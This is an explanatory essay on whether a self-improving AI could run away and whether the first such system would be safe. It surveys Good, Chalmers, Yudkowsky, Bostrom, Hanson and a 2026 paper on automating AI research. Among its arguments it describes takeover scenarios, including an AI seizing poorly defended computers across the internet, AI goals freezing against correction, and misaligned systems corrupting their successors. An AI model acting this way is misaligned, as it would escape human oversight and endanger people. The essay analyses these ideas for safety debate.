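# Could a self-improving AI run away, and would the first one be safe?

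## What self-improvement, program space and a first system mean

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which are in turn better at making the next ones. People have long asked whether this process could carry machines far beyond human ability, and most discussions start from a paragraph by the statistician Irving John Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that such a machine could design even better ones, and that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is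 docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Taken apart, the paragraph has five premises:

1. People can build a machine that surpasses them at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. A machine that designs better than people do can design something better than any machine of theirs, itself included.
4. The step repeats: each new machine is enough better at design to produce another improvement of similar size.
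5. The first machine is docile.

Good expected the first premise to come true by 2000. The second is hard to deny, and the third follows from the other two if people designed the machine in question. Good gives no argument for the fourth in the paragraph, only the word "unquestionably". The philosopher David Chalmers saw that the case rests on this fourth premise, and in *The Singularity* (2010) he named it the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also listed ways it could fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit. More intelligent systems may not be better designers. Or returns may diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If the gains kept halving forever, intelligence would level off about 21% above where it began.

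The premise about docility differs from the others because the explosion doesn't depend on it. It is also often left out. Chalmers ends his quotation of Good just before it, as does the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in a survey of self-improving software, but Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote the whole sentence in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. Nearly everything that people now write about the safety of self-improving AI is about this premise.

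Chalmers says the argument for an intelligence explosion holds even if there is no single thing called intelligence. It requires only some capacity that can be used to increase itself, such as programming ability, if better programmers can build still better programmers. Other abilities then improve only to the extent that they correlate with it. He thinks such a correlation is more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

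### Three things that share the name

People use "self-improvement" for a program that rewrites its own code, for a model that designs and trains its successor, and for a research organisation in which AI does a growing share of the work. A successor is the next system in the chain, either a rewritten copy of the old one or a newly trained model. In late 2026, these three kinds of self-improvement are at very different stages.

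A self-modifying program can change its own code, weights (the numbers in which a trained model stores what it has learned) or surrounding software, and then runs in the changed form. Self-modification is common. Computer viruses, as Yampolskiy (2015) points out in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, alter their own code to hide from detection software, but this doesn't make them better at anything. A program can also improve itself for a while and then stop. In Yampolskiy's example, a program that makes other programs run faster might gain 20% when someone first applies it to itself, 3% the second time, and nothing after a few more rounds. He kept the word "recursive" for software that gets better at improving itself, and in 2015 he knew of none.

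Programs that improve themselves in a limited way now exist. In a preprint of November 2026, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues let a language model with 27 billion weights edit those weights. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another, and the newspaper found no independent replication. The start-up Weco had reported a longer chain of improvements in July. In its AIDE² system, which ran unsupervised for eight days, one agent (a program that carries out a task over many steps) rewrote the code of another, producing seven successive improved versions. Good's fourth premise requires that an improved version be better at producing the next improvement. Nobody has shown this, according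 to 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese survey of the field.

No one has publicly reported a model that designs and trains a better successor on its own. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by the company that makes the Claude models, defines this as recursive self-improvement and adds, "We are not there yet." AI systems can already do some of the separate steps. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes asking a commercial AI system, in a single prompt and as an ordinary user, to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. The system did so without further help, and when he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated several. But the new model was far weaker than the one that trained it, as expected given the small amount of computing power available, and a chain of such successors would get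 weaker at each step. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, nonetheless put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in May 2026.

Research organisations in which AI does a growing share of the work already exist. Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that its engineers ship roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Yampolskiy called this kind of arrangement indirect self-improvement, though he doubted that it deserved the name while the scientists involved remained unenhanced. The code figures are evidence about the organisation and don't show that the model could do without it, because people there still choose what to build and judge whether it worked.

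### Four claims that are easy to run together

"AI improves AI", "AI research is fully automated", "progress accelerates by itself" and "intelligence explodes" are separate claims, and none of them implies the next.

"AI improves AI" means only that there is a feedback loop, in which the output of today's system is an input to tomorrow's. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that most technologies arguably have such loops and that AI has had them for a long time. For example, a model that cleans the next model's training data improves AI, even if humans do every other step.

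Full automation would mean that AI does all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues define a related term, automatability, as the point at which AI can make improvements on its own at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost. Firms might still employ people after that point, because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly. Full automation also does not guarantee that progress accelerates. Suppose that AI does all the research, the supply of computing power stays fixed, and each halving of the cost of training a model takes twice as much research as the last. Progress speeds up only if the improved AI does research more than twice as fast as before. If it is less than twice as fast, progress slows over time.

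Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up even if human labour and computing power stay fixed. It doesn't entail full automation, because human researchers could still be at work as long as the acceleration doesn't depend on hiring more of them. It doesn't entail an explosion either. Cunningham and colleagues note that a loop strong enough to accelerate progress at one time can weaken afterwards, which would produce a growth spurt. They also allow for acceleration in "narrow" capabilities, where AI gets ever better at optimising AI research benchmarks without much change in what it can do elsewhere.

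Authors disagree about how extreme growth must be to count as an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Suppose machines do the research, and their speed doubles each time they complete what would have been two years of work at their starting speed. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and so on, so their speed goes to infinity within four years. Chalmers says that physics would interrupt this. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, call sustained growth of this sort a strong assumption, since frictions in finite systems usually bend the curve into an S long before the limit. Muehlhauser (2012), answering a critic of Chalmers, required only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. An argument about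 safety needs only this weaker sense, because growth that flattens far above human ability is still enough to worry about. From here on, "intelligence explosion" and "runaway" mean self-sustaining acceleration that carries AI far beyond human ability.

"Recursive self-improvement" has been used for most of these meanings. In May 2026 Axios used it for AI that helps to speed up AI research, which is already happening. A month later Anthropic used it for an AI that develops its successor with full autonomy, which no AI does yet. Yampolskiy's definition, in which the improvements grow more substantial over time, is closer to self-sustaining acceleration. Two people who agree that recursive self-improvement "has begun" may therefore mean different things. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation in September 2026 and concluded that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain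 acceleration, though they seemed to be strengthening.

### Program space

Program space is the set of all possible programs, which a designer or a training process searches. The second part of the subject is about which of these programs the search might find.

A toy language gives an idea of what program space looks like. Suppose it has eight instructions, each a single character, and two of them are opening and closing brackets that mark a loop and have to pair up. There are 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion, ten-instruction programs. The brackets pair up in about 157 million of them, or one in seven, and only those can run. At a hundred instructions the share falls to about six in a thousand, and real programming languages have far more rules. Most of the programs that run do nothing anyone would want. For example, they add one to a number and then subtract it, or repeat a loop for ever. Even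 fewer programs improve themselves, because on top of its ordinary work such a program needs a procedure for altering its own code and telling whether the result is better, and ten instructions are too few for that.

The safe target is the part of this small remainder of program space whose programs improve themselves usefully and stay harmless to people as they do. It can't be larger than the set of all useful self-improving programs, and people disagree about how much smaller it is.

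Even if almost no programs are safe, it doesn't follow that the program we get will almost certainly be unsafe, because people don't pick programs at random. Hardly any strings of letters are English sentences, yet people write English sentences routinely. Yampolskiy describes one method that does go through every string of source code, up to some size limit, and selects one that provably brings an improvement. In theory it finds a better program whenever there is one, but no computer could finish the search. Programmers instead write code for a purpose, and a training process starts from a model that does badly and adjusts its weights in small steps towards a better score. Each of these approaches covers only a tiny part of the space.

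The chance of finding a safe program therefore depends a good deal on what the search selects for, not just on how many safe programs there are. If a training process rewards useful work, it will tend to find programs that do useful work, or at least score well on its test of useful work. It will find safe ones only to the extent that the test, or something else about the search, favours them.

### The first system and the argument in three steps

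The first system is the first AI able to carry on its own improvement without human researchers. It need not be Good's ultraintelligent machine. Chalmers notes that recursive self-improvement could in principle begin below human level, with a system that is poor at most things but able to design a better version of itself. Conitzer raises borderline cases, asking whether the name still fits if the AI does all the work but people keep supplying its hardware or approve each step. It does under the definition above, since approving research is not the same as doing it. He worries that people who approve each step may stop understanding what they approve and let the process continue because the AI argues that it is safe.

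The term "one system" is also imprecise. Good (1962) imagined several such machines communicating with each other, and remarked that if they communicated closely enough, whether they were one machine or several would be a matter of definition. He thought there should eventually be only one, under the control of the United Nations, because several machines might come into conflict.

The argument is short once these terms are defined. Its best-known defender is Yudkowsky, who recast Good's paragraph as a question about how much a system gains by using its intelligence to make itself more intelligent.

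1. **Runaway.** A program good at improving programs could improve itself faster and faster, until it is far beyond human ability.
2. **Narrow target.** Of all the self-improving programs that would be useful, only a small part would be safe, and a search for useful ones is likely to miss that part.
3. **The first system decides.** The first such program might gain a lead that nobody could take back, so its safety would settle the outcome.

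If there is no runaway, safe programs may still be rare, but each system is only somewhat better than the last, and people have time to find a fault in one before they build the next. It then no longer follows that there is only one chance to get it right. If safe programs are common, a runaway may still produce a system that no rival can challenge, but that system is probably harmless, so there is no longer reason to expect disaster. Who owns it would still be a serious question. If a runaway does happen and safe programs are rare, but being first gives no lasting lead, the safety of one system no longer settles the outcome. This is limited comfort, because the rivals that catch up could be unsafe too.

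Support for one step of the argument does not establish the others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes this point about arguments for catastrophe in general, and adds that blocking one route leaves others to be examined. Slow, widely shared AI development could still go badly for reasons unrelated to this argument.

The third step also assumes goal preservation, meaning that a program's successors pursue the same goals as the program did. By the time the lead has become decisive, the system that holds it will be a distant successor of the one that people built and tested. Without goal preservation, the safety of the first system would not settle the outcome, because a harmless first system could have a harmful descendant that holds the lead.

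## The case for a sudden runaway and a narrow safe target

A small circle of people defends all three steps of the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has written about self-improving AI since the 1990s, devised most of the case. Anna Salamon, Luke Muehlhauser and Nate Soares have worked with him at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, gave the case its best-known academic form in *Superintelligence* (2014).

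Yudkowsky set out his view of the runaway in late 2008, in an exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson that MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is a nickname for a rise in capability that takes weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The resulting system could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades to develop. Yudkowsky also expected the rise to be local, meaning that one system would get far ahead of everything else. Hanson objected mainly to this last claim, while most critics doubted the speed.

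### When the improver is the thing being improved

Yudkowsky argued that any solved problem rests on several levels of earlier work. An engineer who designs a bridge uses knowledge of gravity. The scientific method produced that knowledge, human brains invented the method, and natural selection produced the brains. In an AI, the programmers take the place of natural selection. If someone asks a capable enough AI to write a chess program, it uses the knowledge and skills it has, and the levels stay separate, as they do for the engineer.

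Now suppose someone gives the AI another programming task, which is to find a better way to store and retrieve memories. The AI uses the old method for its own memories, so it can install the new one in itself. It then does all its work with a better memory, including finding the next improvement. The work the mind does has become the process that shapes the mind. Yudkowsky called this recursion, and he thought it differed in kind from anything in history.

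Many readers told him that humanity had long been improving itself in this way. He replied that agriculture fed more inventors and science gave them better methods, but neither rewrote the neural circuitry that does the inventing. He said one has to compare a human with a chimpanzee to see what a change in that circuitry can do.

Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the total received grows linearly, *y = mt*, and reaches $30 after three years. If the owner buys more bonds with it, the interest compounds. The total's growth rate then depends on the total itself, *dy/dt = my*, so it grows exponentially. Yudkowsky used these equations to explain why he distrusted past trends, which came from brains that stayed the same while their knowledge grew. He didn't think anyone could describe a self-improving AI by solving equations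 like these.

Yudkowsky appealed to evolution to argue that the loop would speed up rather than fade. Natural selection has no insight and applies roughly constant pressure, yet it didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. The human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size. So better brains did not become drastically harder to find, at least up to the human level. Those brains then produced knowledge that grew exponentially or faster. If that knowledge feeds back into the process that improves brains, he concluded, progress should be either very fast or almost nonexistent.

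Yudkowsky had examples of self-improvement that produced almost no lasting acceleration. An optimising compiler, like the program in Yampolskiy's example, soon runs out of ways to speed itself up. EURISKO, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, found some better rules, used those to find a few more, and then stopped improving. For an AI to progress at a pace people could follow, the returns to self-improvement would have to diminish at exactly the right rate. Yudkowsky called this the soft-takeoff keyhole and thought an AI was unlikely to meet this condition.

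The claim that a soft takeoff would have to pass through a narrow keyhole is the weakest part of the argument. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) says that no mathematics will predict the course of a runaway, and a reader asked how he could then call a soft takeoff unlikely. He answered that one can estimate the size of the keyhole an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth without predicting exactly where the asteroid will go. Astronomers can do this because they know roughly how an asteroid's possible paths are distributed, but nobody knows the comparable distribution for the growth rates of self-improving AI. Another reader pointed out that *m* in the compound-interest equation can take any value, and no special value separates slow growth from fast. So the equations don't establish "flatline or foom", which is a judgement about what is plausible.

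Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect a jump, and they depend less on recursion. In one example, an AI on a thousand processors needs fifty years to carry out the improvements it has already planned. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or finds paying work and rents more. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it improve only ten times as fast, fifty years would become five, and every later improvement to its code would also run on all the added machines. He remarked that hominid brains grew fivefold in about five million years, whereas a successful AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. He thought the runaway would really start once an AI understood AI research well enough to rewrite the standard textbook on it.

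### The chain reaction

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared the self-improvement loop with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The average number of further fissions that each fission causes is called *k*. Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile. With the 57th in place, he had the last control rod drawn out in stages. Each time, the radiation rose and levelled off, until a final pull of twelve inches brought *k* to 1.0006. The radiation then doubled every two minutes, and Fermi let it run for 28 minutes, during which it increased roughly 16,000-fold.

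For an AI, *k* would be the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If *k* is 0.9, one improvement leads to a total of ten, including itself, and then the process stops. If *k* is 1.1, the first few rounds look much the same, but the fiftieth round alone brings more than a hundred improvements.

Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact. A pile repeats one reaction, while a programmer can make a particular improvement to a line of code only once and then has to find a different one. He meant the analogy to show only that a small change in the cause can take a process across a threshold. Someone who had watched 56 layers do nothing dramatic and expected the same of the 57th would have been badly wrong. Fermi knew where the pile's threshold was because he understood uranium, but the analogy doesn't tell us where the threshold for AI lies, or whether there is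 one.

In 2013 Yudkowsky added that the reaction in the pile grew slowly because it depended on the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that came late, from the decay of fission products. Without them *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If *k* had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI the corresponding delay is the time between finding an improvement and having a better improver. That delay is very short for an AI that edits its own software, but an AI that needs better chips has to wait for someone to build a factory.

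### Returns on thinking, and effort against difficulty

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much an AI gains by using its thinking to improve itself, and sketched three answers.

The first answer is that *k* is well below 1, because most search problems are so large that each equal gain in performance takes several times as much computing as the last. Suppose each extra unit of ability takes ten times as much work as the one before. A million units of work then yield six units of ability, and adding those six to the million and trying again yields almost nothing more. Yudkowsky called this the intelligence fizzle. The second answer is that *k* is just above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy, and that AI raises the growth rate gradually because no single system contributes more than a tiny share of all progress. He attributed roughly this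 view to Hanson, who had predicted an economy that doubles in a month to a year.

The third answer is Yudkowsky's own. Agriculture, science and computers all brought large gains, although nobody could use those gains to enlarge or speed up the human brain. An AI could use its gains to enlarge or speed up its own mind, so its growth should be steeper than ours has been. He was more cautious here than in 2008, though. Chess offers evidence in both directions, since exponentially more computing power gives a fixed chess program only steady gains in rating, while chess algorithms had lately improved much faster than chess hardware. Yudkowsky asked each side to write down its curve of returns so that some of the curves could be refuted with historical evidence, and he called the matter an open problem.

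Bostrom's *Superintelligence* models the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort applied to improving it (optimisation power) divided by the difficulty of improving it (recalcitrance). At first, the effort comes from human designers. After a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of the effort, which then grows with the system's intelligence.

Suppose that doubling the AI's intelligence doubles the effort going into improving it. If the difficulty of improvement stays constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If the difficulty also doubles each time, the two cancel and intelligence rises by the same amount every year, so there is no explosion. If the difficulty falls as intelligence rises, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Dividing effort by difficulty helps because it takes both into account, while people who say "the easy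 discoveries come first" consider only difficulty and those who imagine a million tireless programmers consider only effort.

Bostrom gave reasons why the difficulty might be low just as a system approaches the human level. A nearly complete system may lack only one component, large amounts of hardware may already be available, and the system can read what people have already written. Muehlhauser and Salamon, in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), emphasised that any digital mind has advantages over a brain because people can copy it, run it on faster hardware and edit it directly. Copying increases effort most sharply, because a second expert needs only the computing power to run it. These points make a runaway more plausible, but neither work measures the fraction.

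### How the target becomes narrow

The second step of the argument doesn't depend on speed. Its holders reason as follows:

1. A program that improves itself usefully must be a strong optimiser, good at finding the rare options that rank highest by some standard.
2. Almost any goal can be joined to that ability.
3. For most goals it helps to have more resources and more ability, so a strong optimiser will tend to acquire them, including those that people need.
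4. What people value has many parts, and an outcome that lacks one of them can be worthless.

Hence only a small part of the useful self-improvers have goals that people could safely leave to them.

The first premise follows from Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as the efficient pursuit of goals across many domains. The chess computer Deep Blue steered games towards wins, but it could do nothing else. A system that designs better minds must similarly search a vast range of designs, and as it improves, it can find rarer ones.

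Yudkowsky supports the second premise, which philosophers call the orthogonality thesis, by describing a hypothetical agent. Suppose a program can predict how many paperclips would result from any given action. This is a question of fact, so answering it doesn't require caring about paperclips. If the program is then built to always take the action with the highest predicted number, it becomes an agent that pursues paperclips, and better predictions make it more effective. If the argument works, great ability doesn't guarantee decent goals. But it shows only that such agents are possible, not how often a given way of building AI would produce one.

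The third premise explains why an odd goal would do harm. A system built to fill space with giant cheesecakes needs matter and energy, as does one built to spread happy civilisations. Either could use up the resources people need to live without being hostile to them.

The fourth combines a claim about complexity with a claim about fragility. The first is that happiness, freedom, justice, beauty and the rest do not reduce to one another or to a simple formula. Yudkowsky states it in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing, and holds that a full description of human values would be long. "Just make people happy" is short, but a strong optimiser might satisfy it in ways that nobody would want. The claim about fragility comes from his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. A powerful system that respected every human value except our dislike of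 boredom might find the single best experience and replay it for ever, which would be dreadful despite preserving almost all of our values.

If a goal had twenty parts and a designer had an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting all twenty right would be only about 12%. Critics of this kind of calculation begin by pointing out that the parts may not be independent, because a training process that picks up one human value may pick up many together.

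The conclusion also doesn't follow directly from the fourth premise. Boredom matters if a system will shape the entire future, but a program that does a limited job, leaves the rest to people and lets them switch it off could be harmless without containing all of human value. Yudkowsky accepts that one could design an agent that doesn't improve itself as fast as possible, but he expects that restraint to be hard to write into its preferences. So the target is as narrow as claimed only if this kind of restraint is also rare or disappears as the program improves, and neither follows from the complexity of human value.

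Yudkowsky thinks that people could, "in principle and in difficult practice", build what he calls a Friendly AI, whose goals its programmers choose and which keeps those goals as it improves. But in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he calls an unfriendly AI the default outcome of a foom.

### Why a mistake in the first system would last

The same post explains how an error could become permanent. An AI might start with nearly the right goals and improve itself haphazardly at first. These changes make it more capable overall, but some may also shift its goals. Later it becomes able to guarantee that a change leaves its goals intact. From then on it keeps whatever goals it has, including the accidental ones, because changing them would serve those goals badly. Yudkowsky's remedy was to begin with a design so well understood that its goals would survive a billion successive rewrites.

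Yudkowsky argues that if a system can overtake everyone within weeks, people can't rely on noticing bad behaviour and restraining it afterwards. If it gains a lead that no rival can challenge, no other system can correct it either. Hanson remarked that if a runaway took two years and became visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unprecedented. His argument then depends on secrecy as well as speed, and a project that employs thousands of people and fills several data centres is harder to hide than the one he had in mind.

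Yudkowsky and Soares make a different argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and it would apply even if AI capabilities rose more slowly. Engineers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to overpower people, but must then rely on those methods for a system strong enough to do so. Engineers in other fields learn from collapsed bridges and lost spacecraft, but the first failure with an AI this strong might leave nobody able to learn from it. We can still learn a lot from tests on weaker systems if stronger ones resemble them, so the argument depends on how much systems change as they become strong.

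### Deep learning, and what the argument still needs

In 2008 Yudkowsky pictured a hand-written program that could read and rewrite its own source code. AI instead came from deep learning, in which training sets the weights of a large network, and he later admitted that it had advanced faster than he expected. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at the board game Go after a few days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky wrote that he would have lost money betting against such fast gains, and that reality had turned out more extreme than his own position in the debate with Hanson. In about two years, Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them, and none had redesigned itself. Yudkowsky concluded that one doesn't even need self-improvement to get something that looks like a foom.

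The admission supports the claim that machines can pass through the human range quickly. But it also weakens the case, because his 2008 argument was mostly about self-improvement, and the gains at Go came from human engineers who found a better and simpler design. Those gains are no evidence about what happens when AI does the redesigning.

A reader raised this difficulty in 2008 in the comments on *Hard Takeoff*. He suggested that an AI's code would be short and already well optimised, while its mind would be a huge mass of learned coefficients and connections that the AI might understand no better than we understand our neurons. That describes today's systems fairly well. Another reader replied that an AI that can write a better AI has improved the state of the art, whether or not it calls the result "self", though a successor written from scratch might be less certain to share its goals.

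The claim that the loop changes in kind comes closest to needing a program that rewrites its own code, because Yudkowsky explained it through an AI that edits its own mental algorithms. In 2013 he also counted it as self-improvement if an AI writes an entirely new AI, helps to build a better chip factory or earns money for more computing time, and the question about *k* applies to all of these. A timescale of hours is harder to defend without self-rewriting, because a successor that takes months to train would slow the loop, as the late neutrons slow a chain reaction. An AI can spread to more computers just by copying itself, without rewriting its code.

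The narrow target doesn't depend on self-rewriting, because an AI that never changed its code could still be a strong optimiser with a bad goal. For its goals to freeze, a system needs more than the ability to rewrite itself. It must also be able to tell whether a rewritten copy or a newly trained successor will share its goals. Yudkowsky assumed in 2008 that it would learn to do this. But if a system's goals are encoded in billions of learned numbers, it may be as unable as its makers to read them, and its goals might continue to drift.

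### The September 2026 paper

On 28 September 2026, 22 authors published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a version of the runaway argument that needs no self-rewriting program. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that they wrote in a personal capacity and that the paper came from a programme on AI science and policy at the University of Cambridge. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, a lower bar than Yudkowsky's weeks or hours. They concentrate on software because an improved model can be used to develop the next one almost at once, while new chips take years.

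The authors are most confident about automation. They state that AI systems are on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and that people should take the possibility of full automation in that time seriously. They also say, with little hedging, that AI systems enlarge the research workforce and that the larger workforce produces better AI systems. To estimate how large that workforce could become, they divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) that OpenAI's computers can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 that a model produces in one researcher's working day. This gives 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, assuming that systems as good as expert researchers would need no more computing power to run than today's.

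The paper is more tentative about whether the loop would accelerate. It relies on a quantity called the returns to research effort, which compares much the same two things as Bostrom's fraction. Progress speeds up if this quantity is above 1, because the growing workforce outpaces the growing difficulty of new discoveries, and fades if it is below 1. Historical data from three subfields of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. With average values from these estimates, software quality would first double in 4.5 months, and each later doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today, so a year's progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

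This calculation deserves some caution, because continuing the same series gives infinite progress after about 19 months, only two months later. The authors say that such models break down as progress approaches infinity, and that researchers have checked them only against growth of a few percent a year. The estimates are also imprecise. For two of the three subfields the 90% range extends below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38, so the data are compatible with a loop that fades. The authors add that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period behind the data, so some of the progress that seems to come from research may have come from bigger computers, which would make the true value lower. Improvements that the estimates leave out, such as those made to a model after its main training, could make it higher.

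They are no more certain about the other obstacles. If experiments need to grow in step with the largest models, the limited evidence suggests that software alone can't produce an explosion, but nobody knows whether experiments do need to grow that way. There are no good data on which research tasks will resist automation. Training runs can take three months or more, and the authors say it is unclear how far one can get around that. They follow Cunningham and colleagues in judging that the loop is not yet strong enough, though it is probably getting close. The abstract says that automation "could" trigger an explosion. But Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, wrote that self-improving models "will create" one, although he also reported that the authors consider it far from certain.

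The paper supports the rest of Yudkowsky's argument less than its list of signatories might suggest. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems, whose goals differ from what people intend, could corrupt the successors they help build, and that in the extreme case people could lose control for good or die out. They don't claim that safe systems are rare among useful ones. They also say a state might turn a modest lead into a decisive one, but they acknowledge that the spread of AI capabilities to others could preserve the checks on whoever is ahead.

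## The case for gradual improvement shared among many

Most of Yudkowsky's opponents agree that AI will transform the world, and some expect it to happen quickly. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Robin Hanson as expecting AI to come to dominate the economy over roughly a decade, with a still faster transition perhaps a year or two later. But Hanson doubts that one project will outgrow everybody else, and other critics doubt that the decisive change will come without visible warning.

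Hanson bases the decade on the pattern of earlier transitions, such as farming and industry. He thinks it leaves plenty of time for ordinary software testing to catch AI systems that don't do what their makers want. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* asks what rule of inference lets him extend this trend. The question is fair, because a handful of transitions with different causes is a small sample. But his case against a runaway by a single project has other grounds.

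### Many small insights, traded and copied

Hanson thinks a system's capability comes mostly from a large stock of separate pieces of knowledge, and that deep insights about intelligence contribute little. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he describes intelligence as a collection of tools, none of them fully general, and says the more specific tools provide most of the value. If he is right, no single discovery will make a system good at everything, and an AI that redesigns itself will still have to acquire most of its knowledge piece by piece.

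He then argues that innovators find these pieces in small steps. In the performance of the best locomotive available each year since about 1800, the biggest jumps make up only a small part of the total improvement. Similarly, the few most-cited papers in every academic field receive a fairly small share of all citations. The locomotives are better evidence, because citations measure how often researchers refer to an idea, not how much it improves a machine. Hanson accepts that the Go program AlphaGo was a jump, but he thinks computing has produced jumps of that size for 70 years. Big ideas also usually need many small ones before they work.

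His last step is that innovators trade and copy. A firm that buys parts from others shares its gains with its suppliers, and rivals can imitate whatever they learn about its methods, more easily still if everyone uses the same technical standards. If a project makes one improvement in a hundred, it depends on outsiders for the other ninety-nine, and its rivals can get those too. Hanson thinks this is why farming and industry produced less lopsided winners than the origin of life, when one form seems to have eliminated every other. Information had become much easier to copy. So he expects the world to improve more or less together, with no project outgrowing the rest. (Whether a leading AI project could keep its lead is the subject of a later section.)

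### A company whose tools improve its tools

In November 2008, Hanson described an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns tools that help improve one another. Tool A helps improve tool B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. The company sells almost nothing and keeps its improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. In the exchange that he and Yudkowsky later published, he wrote that such loops are common but usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

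To win, UberTool would have to outgrow the rest of the world combined. Suppose it starts with one ten-thousandth of the world's tool research. To match everyone else's output, it must become about ten thousand times as productive as they are, which takes more than thirteen doublings that they don't share. Its tools must therefore keep yielding improvements long after such self-improvement normally stops. Most of the gain must come from a few design choices, because a small team might find a few but not thousands. The company must also need little from suppliers who serve its rivals and keep its methods secret, and governments must not break it up or force it to share.

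Hanson thought the engineer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could show a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few people have understood such a powerful invention so early, yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools hadn't made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

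Yudkowsky answered with his argument about recursion, that better software didn't improve the brains of Engelbart's team. Hanson replied that he didn't see why an AI would gain more this way than a team of people with tools. I think a stronger answer than either is that an AI running as millions of copies could itself be the large community that Engelbart lacked, though it would still need real tasks to learn what works.

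Hanson returned to the subject in his book *The Age of Em*. In a passage reproduced in Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, he compares the lone AI that takes over the world to a comic-book villain and lists fifteen reasons for doubt. He writes that in sixty years of AI research, the overall design of a system had mattered only modestly to its performance. He also argues that humans seem to have overtaken other primates mainly by sharing culture, which a modest difference in brains could have made possible, and that most progress in research doesn't come from a few geniuses. A reader objected that the studies Hanson cites make a much weaker case than his confident sentences suggest, and Muehlhauser agreed.

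Developments since then only partly support Hanson. As he would expect, language models get much of their ability from an enormous mass of detail, in text that millions of people wrote. But they absorb it with one general training method, and a single model can translate, write code and solve maths problems, which fits badly with a picture of many specialised tools. One of his factual premises is also out of date, though his argument about sharing doesn't depend on when human-level AI arrives. In 2019 he thought it was at least a century away, and said he would be very surprised to find a researcher with broad experience of AI who thought it was close. But in the September 2026 paper, Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors predict that AI will soon take over most AI research. They may be wrong, but Hanson can no longer appeal to a consensus of experienced researchers.

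### Slower change before faster change

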